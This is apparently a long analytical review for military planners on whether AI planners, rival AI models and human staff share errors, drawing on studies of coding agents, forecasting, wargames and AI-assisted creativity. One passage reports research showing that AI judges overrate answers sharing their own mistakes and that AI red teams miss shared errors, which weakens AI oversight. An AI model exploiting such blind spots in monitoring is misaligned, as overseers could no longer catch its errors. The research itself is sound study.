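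In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code. They tested 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. They gave each combination the original specification word for word, fifteen worked examples and the rule for comparing rounded numbers. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests.

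Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 had no failures on a million inputs. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, against 115.36 expected under independence, a difference of 29.20 standard deviations. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences is lower than in 1986, but the expected number is high mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences.

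The published counts also imply that sixteen of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs and no others. So most of the 429 coincident failures came from one mistake, which appeared in a third of all the programs in the experiment.

Ron and colleagues traced most failures to two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, which is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. The specification was clear on this point, but the geometry was easy to get wrong.

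A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. It did not make clear which of two ways of measuring an angle to use, and near the threshold the rounding rule made them give different answers. Knight and Leveson had taken great care over this document, and an earlier experiment had exposed some of its defects. They reported that none of the common faults they described came from ambiguity, which may well be true of their programs. Still, this ambiguity remained and caused failures for the agents forty years later, so careful review of a specification doesn't guarantee that it is clear.

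Changing the language or the agent reduced shared failures only slightly. Among pairs of faulty programs, 63% of those in the same language failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those in different languages. The figures were 65% for pairs from the same agent system and 55% for pairs from different ones. Each agent mostly ran its own developer's models, so changing the agent usually changed the model family too, and the study does not separate the two effects. OpenAI's Codex stood out because none of its eleven admitted programs failed.

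### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification with one tempting geometric mistake is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI systems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then checked whether the remaining faulty ones failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

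On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of program pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, by a statistically significant margin. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did. Nogueira and colleagues calculated the chance rate as if all tests within a category were equally hard, so part of the excess presumably reflects the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

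Majority voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. These increases were 43% and 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had been independent. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. A headquarters that asks one model for several plans, or uses another copy of it as a red team, can therefore expect less protection against errors than it would get by using a different model.

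Programs written under different prompting styles failed together nearly as often as programs written under the same style, even though one of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions. If planning models behave similarly, asking one for a creative alternative may produce a plan that looks different but depends on the same error.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. The researchers call this an "illusion of diversity". Courses of action can likewise pass the distinguishability test and still share an underlying flaw.

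The study did not include the largest frontier models of the time. Failures of the stronger models it tested were less correlated with those of other models, so better models might share fewer failures with each other. But the stronger models still repeated their own mistakes, and the gap in failure correlation between same-model and different-model pairs was widest for some of the strongest ones.

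### What voting gained anyway

Because failures were correlated, voting helped much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, but it still helped. The table compares the two launch experiments, using averages over all possible groups of three programs. I calculated the voting figure for 1986 and both independence figures from the published counts.

| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
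|---|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |

In the 2026 experiment, voting within groups of three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

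The one very bad program produced 56% of all the failures, and without it the average single program would have failed 173 times. So most of the improvement from voting came from outvoting that program. Voting did little to correct the circle mistake, because two programs that made it could outvote a third that had the geometry right. Voting helped the students' programs more because their mistakes were more varied.

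Whether that justifies the extra versions depends on how good a single version could be. According to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, Hatton concluded in 1997 that several versions are worthwhile, especially because developers struggle to produce one really good version. The 2026 results are less favourable to combining versions if a developer can identify the best model in advance. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination that beat their best single model, which was fully correct 98% of the time, while the best pairing reached 97%.

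A commander cannot put plans to a majority vote in the same way, but comparing programs can also expose faults. In a reactor-protection project that Bishop describes, researchers ran three programs and investigated all of them whenever any two disagreed. This exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. A similar exercise on the launch programs exposed only 18 of 27, partly because it counted a fault as found only when the correct programs were in the majority. A headquarters that sends inspectors where plans disagree should therefore send them even when most of the planners agree.

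### What carries over to plans

A program in these experiments was correct if it did what the specification required. If the specification had contained a false fact, such as the wrong load rating for a bridge, a program that used it faithfully would have passed every test. The coincident failures in 1986 and 2026 therefore occurred among teams whose shared specification was mostly sound, and false premises would cause additional failures. Bishop similarly warns that relying too much on separate versions may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

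Gaps and ambiguities in a specification cause faults in the programs written from it, and these faults survive testing more often than others. In another reactor-software experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused 12 of the 104 original faults but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* covers twenty programs with seven shared faults, of which only two were difficult. Ambiguities in the specification caused both.

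An ambiguous problem statement may be less dangerous than a clear but false one. In the reactor-protection project, teams in England, Norway and Finland produced programs whose only faults came from the specification. The teams often interpreted it differently, so five of the seven faults appeared in just one program, where a comparison could expose them. Two staffs who read a vague order differently will also produce conflicting plans, and someone may ask why. If the order clearly but wrongly states that a bridge can carry tanks, the staffs have no reason to disagree about it, so comparing their plans won't expose the error.

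The experiments' numbers do not apply to staff plans. Coincident failures in 1986 were about ten times as frequent as independence predicted, which is possible only because each program rarely failed. If two plans each fail 20% of the time, they can fail together at most 20% of the time, or five times the 4% that independence predicts. The experiments also measured failure on a million inputs with known answers. A commander normally carries out one plan, once, and never learns whether the rejected plan would have worked. Without such answers, a headquarters cannot measure as directly how correlated its planners' errors are, or remove shared faults with 1,200 tests as the Hong Kong researchers did.

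The 419 inputs on which sixteen of the AI agents' programs failed were about one in 2,400 of the random inputs, but an enemy who discovered the circle mistake could present that case every time. Unlike a program's output, which is right or wrong whatever anyone does next, a plan's success also depends on how the enemy reacts. Two plans built on the same error may therefore not fail together if the enemy never exploits it against one of them.

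These experiments compared programs only within each group, human or AI. Neither launch experiment tested a human's program against an AI agent's, although both used the same specification. The two groups' failures may overlap, since rounding near an angle threshold caused trouble in both 1986 and 2026. Running the students' and agents' programs on the same million inputs would show how often they fail on the same ones.

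## How far people's unaided errors coincide with those of AI systems

Researchers in medicine, forecasting and psychology have given people and AI systems the same cases and recorded which ones each got wrong. Most of these cases require a single judgment, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant. A plan depends on many such judgments, including whether a bridge can carry tanks, so the results apply more directly to its parts than to the whole.

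### People who never saw the AI's answer

An AI usually recommends an answer, which a person then accepts or rejects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. These people had judged skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, possible deepfakes, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and whether an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers calculated what the procedure would have produced with every possible pair of unaided people. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In the studies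 that allowed a comparison by skill, the least accurate third of people gained 8 points and the most accurate third gained 1.9. The procedure required a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases.

The gain came from cases the AI got right. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time.

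When the AI was wrong and the first person had correctly disagreed, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who had judged correctly and then saw the wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time. But they also rejected 66% of the good advice, so the 80% doesn't show that they could recognise bad advice; mostly they kept their first answer. The 80% may be somewhat high. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers inferred the rejection rate by comparing groups, and they counted any shift away from the AI's answer as full rejection.

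The tiebreakers' 47% accuracy, slightly worse than a coin toss, is the more troubling number for a headquarters. They had complete procedural independence, and another person had just answered the same question correctly. The published figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time across all cases. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to people's errors, the tiebreakers should have done at least that well. The most likely reason they didn't is that many of the cases that misled the AI, such as unusual lesions or well-made fakes, were also hard for people.

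On average across the datasets, the AI was wrong in 23 cases out of 100. People were right in 13 of those 23 cases and in 56 of the other 77, which gives a rough estimate of 0.15 for the error correlation. The estimate is about 0.2 using the tiebreakers' rates of 71% and 47%, which come from a statistical model that weights the cases differently. If a staff and a machine each failed 20% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the staff's plan would fail in 36% of the cases where the machine's plan failed, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

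An AI planner may well have more in common with its staff than these systems had with the people in the datasets. Nearly all of the systems were specialised classifiers, such as an image network trained to recognise skin cancer or a formula fitted to court records. Only the headlines dataset used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5. A language model that plans river crossings has probably been trained on the officers' own manuals, whereas the skin cancer network learned from labelled photographs and not from dermatologists' textbooks.

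The separate procedure raised average accuracy, but on the cases the AI got wrong, it was right 17 percentage points less often than a person working alone. This is partly because, once the AI is wrong, the right answer can win only if both people choose it. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the other differences stayed the same, it would do worse than AI advice once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. An enemy who can make the problems harder might push the AI's accuracy that low.

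On some questions, an AI could be a better check on an officer than another officer from the same school. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite earlier research in which people's decisions were more correlated with other people's than with machines'. In six datasets, the procedure named in the title was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The advantage shrinks as people's and machines' decisions become more alike. When people's decisions are highly correlated both with other people's and with machines', Berger and colleagues find no combination of human and machine accuracy at which the procedure beats both the human vote and the AI alone.

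### Language models and the people whose writing they learned from

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may also learn people's mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that when models, small or large, chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, they tended to choose the one that most often misled students. A commander would see such matching mistakes as agreement. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes similar lapses in everyday reasoning problems by people and 46 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Changing one word or the framing of a problem could make both groups more or less accurate.

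In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found positive correlations between people's and language models' errors in forecasting events and the results of social-science studies. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Byun and Wilder also work out when a person who is unsure of an AI's quality can be certain of gaining from it. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person is willing to assume, and γ the largest covariance between the two sides' errors that the person cannot rule out. Let v be the share of the variance in the person's own estimate that is noise. In their basic model, some way of using the AI is guaranteed to improve on ignoring it only if

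γ < δ·v

If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, the condition becomes harder to meet as the person gets better, because a good estimate contains little noise. An excellent staff officer therefore needs stronger assurance about shared errors than a poor one. The condition concerns a guarantee, so the AI may still help on average when the condition fails. But a headquarters that adopts a new planner with no record of results is in roughly the position the model describes.

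People and AI systems do not always make the same errors, and the overlap depends on the task and on the AI's training. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of language models, fine-tuned for the task, with the majority vote of 48 senior experts on 89 research pitches. The pair was wrong on 33 pitches and the majority vote on 52. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 19 pitches, and the actual number was 20. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), human and AI errors hardly overlapped in one dataset, although people could correct the AI in relatively few cases across the study.

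### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

When people and AI systems make the same errors today, it can be hard to tell whether the AI learned from people or people have been consulting the AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to distinguish these explanations using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Very few forecasters could have consulted such a model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

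Spiro gave resolved yes-or-no questions to three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and calculated how far they and the Metaculus crowd overestimated or underestimated the probability of events on each topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the probability of technology events by 25 percentage points and geopolitical events by 7. The models overestimated both by almost exactly the same amounts. On economics and health, the models overestimated by 8 and 12 points, while the crowd was close to correct. The correlation between the models' errors and the crowd's was 0.87 across topics, but there were only five topics, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

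Spiro concludes that the models inherited biases that people already had. That is plausible, but the events may instead have surprised everyone. There were only 16 technology questions from before ChatGPT, and if unusually few of the events happened, any reasonable forecaster would look too optimistic. Inherited bias would continue on the next set of questions, whereas a run of surprises might not. Under either explanation, people who had never seen the models' forecasts would have erred in the same direction as the models.

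Spiro also tested whether the models influenced people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the eventual outcomes. After allowing for the outcomes, Spiro detected no separate influence from the models. This is weak evidence that there was none, since the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced and were more accurate than all three models, so a tired, less practised staff officer reading a confident AI summary might be easier to influence.

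### A second AI from another company

If a headquarters doubts that its officers are independent of its AI planner, Spiro's results suggest that buying a second planner from a different company may not help much. The three models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet the average correlation between their errors across 568 questions was 0.77. It was 0.78 after removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. If three equally accurate forecasters' errors are that strongly correlated, averaging their forecasts is about as good as having 1.2 independent forecasters.

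The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how far the models share faults, because some of it reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

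*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set of exam questions with four options, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random errors. On a harder set, usually with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

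Choosing models from different companies reduced matching errors only a little. On the first set, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. On the second set the difference was 7 points, after allowing for architecture and size as well. Accuracy could matter more, since wrong answers on the first set matched about 13 points more often when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So two of the best models from rival companies could make more similar errors than two mediocre ones from the same company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

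Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. After they subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone, the remaining similarity was higher among the more capable models. In the study of twelve models on programming problems, by contrast, the stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models. It is therefore still unclear whether better AI planners will share more errors or fewer.

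A second AI could also review the first one's plan instead of writing its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. An AI red team would tend to miss the errors it shares with the planner.

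These studies tested models that newer ones have replaced, on questions that had right answers. Current models can differ a good deal on matters of judgment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among courses of action in 76 crisis scenarios. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons.

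Some of that variety comes from randomness within each model. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis prompt to the same model five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of prompts. The scenarios also have no correct answer, so the study measures preferences rather than errors.

### Experts and language models in the same wargame

The closest military comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the US president in two moves, the first of which included rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game, with the same briefing and options.

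At a general level, the models' responses resembled the experts'. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models ordered forces to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. In the second move, all three models increased domestic arms production more often than the experts did.

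The experts and the simulated players differed more in how they reached their choices. The experts argued, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no detectable difference to the models' choices. A headquarters that asks a model to simulate a quarrelsome staff may get the same opinion from every simulated member.

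One result may reflect a blind spot shared by the experts and the models. The organisers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference detectably affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, though GPT-3.5 did respond to the crew's training. The experts and all three models responded to how aggressively China behaved. The game had no correct answer, so nobody can say that the weapon's accuracy should have changed the decisions, but a commander would expect the experts, the models or both to take it into account.

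A newer comparison, which used students instead of experts, found less agreement. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six recent models the same reading and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time, and second-round agreement was roughly at that level. Part of the drop occurred because the exercise with the most agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round.

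Such differences are not evidence that people and models err independently, because they show only that the two groups' preferences differ. Similarly, the matching frequencies in the 2024 game show only that the groups have similar tendencies. In both studies, people and models worked from the same briefing, so a false fact in it could have misled them all, whatever actions they chose. Nobody appears to have run a wargame with a planted error to see whether experts and models would catch it separately.

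### How much agreement to expect

To judge whether two sources agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much they would agree if they were independent. The usual baseline accounts only for how accurate each source is. But Eckhardt and Lee showed that when some questions are harder than others, sources that have never influenced each other still agree more than this baseline predicts.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used a baseline that also allows for question difficulty. They analyzed the same two sources of exam results as Kim and colleagues, using a method from educational testing that predicts the chance of a right answer from each model's estimated ability and each question's estimated difficulty. After they accounted for these predictions, most of the correlation between models' errors disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive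 to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend.

Allowing for more causes of agreement doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They therefore advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds which causes the baseline should cover, then check whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable choices. On the larger dataset, they found dependence that they were unwilling to explain away. The models grouped more by developer and model family than by skill.

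If the staff and the AI planner both misjudge a bridge, the brigade is stuck at the river whether the two share a bad habit or the bridge was hard to assess. The rate at which both fail, unadjusted for difficulty, is therefore the right measure of how much protection the second plan gives. Adjusting that rate for difficulty helps in choosing a remedy. If difficulty explains the joint failures, the headquarters needs better information about hard cases, and replacing one planner with another of the same ability won't help much. If shared training explains them, a planner with different training might help.

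Jo and colleagues' second finding is more awkward for a headquarters. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, though they probably have much in common. The correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. Members of a uniform group get the same questions wrong, so the method classes those questions as hard, because nothing in the data shows that someone with a different background would have found them easy.

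Suppose a headquarters tests five planners, some human and some AI, on 100 questions with known answers. All five learned from the same manual, and all five miss the same ten questions. An analyst who estimates difficulty from these scores will rate those ten as very hard and find no sign of shared error. If five planners from another tradition then take the test and get most of the ten right, the questions no longer look hard, and the analyst can see that the first group shared an error.

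Unlike that analyst, a headquarters in the middle of an operation has no answer key. When its staff and the machine agree about the bridge, the headquarters cannot tell whether the question was easy or both used the same bad entry. Exercises with known answers can help distinguish these cases, but only if some of the people or systems taking part learned from different material.

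## Experiments on people who see a machine's answer before forming their own

In the studies above, people mostly judged cases without seeing an AI's answer. Officers in a headquarters, however, may see the machine's plan before they start their own. Researchers have measured how an early example affects later work by showing it to some people and not others, then comparing the results. The first such experiments on designers predate today's AI systems.

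### Copying the example, flaws included

In 1991 Jansson and Smith gave engineering design students a simple design problem and an hour to produce as many solutions as they liked. All the students received a written description of the problem, and one group also received a picture of an example solution. The researchers had listed the example's characteristic features beforehand, and they counted how many appeared in each student's designs.

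The group with the picture reproduced significantly more of those features, including some that were obvious flaws for the task, according to *Using Precedents in a Design Task*. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, so a count would not have revealed the fixation. One of the experiments used professional engineers, according to *Idea fixation in design*, so the effect is not confined to students. Telling participants to avoid the example's faulty features did not reduce fixation in Jansson and Smith's work, though some later researchers had more success with warnings.

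Training seems to affect whether people fixate on an example. When Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment in 1996, mechanical engineers fixated on the example and industrial designers did not. They attributed this to industrial design courses, which push students to produce something distinctive. However, they scored only technical principles and functional details, so the designers may have copied the example's shape without it affecting their scores. Staff officers are probably closer to the engineers, because their training rewards solutions that troops have practised. In one of Purcell and Gero's experiments, people fixated only on an example that was familiar to them. A plan from a machine trained on the army's own manuals will look familiar to anyone who has studied them.

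People can stay fixed on the first idea they see even when they ask a machine for more. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch characters for a chatbot in 20 minutes. Everyone saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no further help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could generate pictures with the AI tool Midjourney.

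The estimates from their statistical model imply that a typical sketch shared about 24% of the example's features when people had no help, 33% when they had image search and 35% when they had Midjourney. The difference between the two tools is too small to be meaningful, but sketches made with either tool shared more of the example's features than sketches made without help. There was weaker evidence that people with Midjourney also produced fewer and less varied sketches. Some participants stopped copying the example but started copying Midjourney's pictures, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call "fixation displacement".

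### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. About a third worked without AI. The rest could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence starting ideas, with some limited to one idea and others allowed up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

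Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. Usefulness meant roughly whether the story could become a published book. Gains were largest among the least creative writers and almost zero among the most creative.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with embeddings, in which a language model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group, and access to five ideas made it 0.72 points more similar. These shifts are small, but they are about a tenth of the range among unaided stories, which was 8.1 points.

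Access to an AI idea also made stories more similar to the machine's ideas. Unaided stories scored 82.9 on average for similarity to an AI idea on the same topic, which their writers had never seen. Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 4.3 points higher, or about 5%. This comparison matters more to a headquarters than the first, because a rival plan protects the commander only if it differs from the machine's plan.

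Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tire. Before answering, each person ranked example ideas. In the control group, the examples were the six latest ideas from earlier participants in the same group. In other groups, the examples also included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, either labeled or unlabeled.

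Seeing many AI examples made participants' ideas more diverse, measured by the distance between embeddings. The effect size was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups. Seeing only a few had little or no effect. Individual ideas were no more creative, however many examples participants saw.

Much of the conflict comes from what the control groups saw. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw no ideas before they started. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group saw other people's ideas, and their own ideas grew more alike as each person copied a little from the last. The AI examples came from outside that chain and repeatedly interrupted the copying, but ideas from people outside the chain might have done the same. Because everyone in that experiment saw ideas first, it cannot show whether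 seeing AI ideas makes people's ideas more varied than seeing none.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that their participants only saw AI ideas mixed in with human ones, whereas people in most other studies ask an AI for help and build on its suggestions. An experiment by Anderson and colleagues, mentioned in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), provides some support for this. People using ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas than people using a different creativity tool, so AI can narrow ideas even when the comparison group also has help.

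Both explanations may be right, but for different staffs. A few machine ideas might help officers who have talked themselves into agreement, while officers who have been working separately have more independent thinking to lose.

Diversity among people is also weak evidence that they are independent of a machine. If ten officers each borrowed a different idea from the same AI planner, their plans would look diverse, but all ten would depend on it. When Ashkinaze and colleagues labelled the AI ideas, people borrowed more from them for the harder objects. They tested only five objects, so this finding is tentative. If officers behave the same way, they will rely on the machine most for hard problems, where it is most likely to be wrong.

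### What the newer studies add

Most later work supports Doshi and Hauser. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. AI use made ideas, designs and texts more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a shorter version of the analysis, reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more typical of its group than an unaided piece is of its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

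The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they could answer almost anything, such as when listing uses for a tire. This is a concern for planning staffs, because their orders and constraints define the problem closely. The difference between tasks may also help explain why Ashkinaze and colleagues found no narrowing, although it would not explain a reversed effect.

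An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that AI use made people's output more alike only in some settings. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier studies each tested particular models at one moment, and that more capable models could be more varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), though, GPT-4 drew on a narrower range of ideas than people did. Its 200 product ideas fell into 16 of the 35 squares on a map of meanings, while 200 ideas from people fell into 20.

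A commander may still want what the machine adds. *One Tool, One Taste?* also describes a crowdsourcing contest in which people working without AI produced more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher for feasibility and value. Staffs screen courses of action for feasibility, so they would tend to keep the assisted plans and discard those most likely to differ from the machine's.

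### After the tool is gone

A staff might train with an AI planner for months and then write its rival plans without it. Whether that training still affects the plans is a separate question from how the tool affects the staff while they are using it.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students through a week of creative tasks. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT while the other 30 continued alone. On days 7 and 30, everyone worked without ChatGPT. The table shows the results for the daily task of listing uses for an object. Similarity compares the embeddings of different students' answers. Spread measures how widely the answers are scattered on a two-dimensional map of those embeddings.

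| | Similarity, no ChatGPT | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Spread, no ChatGPT | Spread, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (nobody used it) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Day 7 (nobody used it) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Day 30 (nobody used it) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

The ChatGPT group's ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness while participants had the tool, but most of that advantage disappeared when they lost it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the similarity among the group's ideas persisted.

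The evidence for persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gap in similarity fell from an average of 0.13 during use to 0.03 the day after, and the spread showed no narrowing on day 7. By day 30 the gap had grown to 0.06, although a habit would be expected to fade over a month. Each day had a different object, and the unaided group's similarity alone varied between 0.30 and 0.48 between days in the middle of the week. The gap on day 30 is statistically significant, but each idea appears in many of the pairs being compared, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

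Liu and colleagues also write that the students went on producing "AI-like responses", but they compared the students only with each other, not with ChatGPT. The students could have become more alike without becoming more like ChatGPT, and a headquarters would need to know which happened.

De Rooij and Biskjaer looked separately at studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, and the similarity seemed to carry over to those tasks. They call this evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

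*AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a much larger study, by Riedl and Bogert, of 52,000 players on a chess site who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback made individuals better but reduced the variety of play across the site, as players converged on similar openings. Chess players normally study with such tools and then play without them, much as a staff might train with an AI planner and then plan alone. Some of the convergence may be players learning which openings are good. But an opponent can prepare for a popular opening even if it is good, just as an enemy can prepare for a commonly used way of crossing a river.

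### Answering first

If seeing the machine's answer first draws people towards it, the obvious remedy is to have them write their own answer before they look. Few experiments have tested this on tasks where people come up with ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that research on whether AI makes people's work more alike has rarely varied the stage at which the person contributes.

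*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors. Some worked without AI, some started from ideas an AI supplied, and some wrote down their own ideas for an AI to refine.

Starting from the AI's ideas made the metaphors more alike in both language groups. Non-native speakers otherwise contributed more variety than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable. When the AI instead refined people's own ideas, the variety remained. Most writers still had a reason to start from the AI's ideas, because this raised the ratings of their individual work.

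However, the experiment changed two things at once. The writers who kept their variety wrote before using the AI, but they also used it as an editor rather than a source of ideas. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to show everyone the same AI idea and vary only whether people saw it before or after writing their own.

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote an idea and then developed it with a language model. Their revised ideas were more diverse than their first ones when the model's replies were questions. When the replies were suggestions, the ideas became less diverse in the first experiment but stayed diverse in a second. An officer who drafts a plan alone and then uses an AI planner to improve it could therefore still end up with a plan closer to the machine's than the first draft was.

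More variety is not always useful. People using a model with no special instructions also produced fairly diverse ideas, and the researchers suspect this was partly because some ideas ignored the constraints of the task. Similarly, a plan for a river crossing that ignored the brigade's fuel supply would add variety but would not help.

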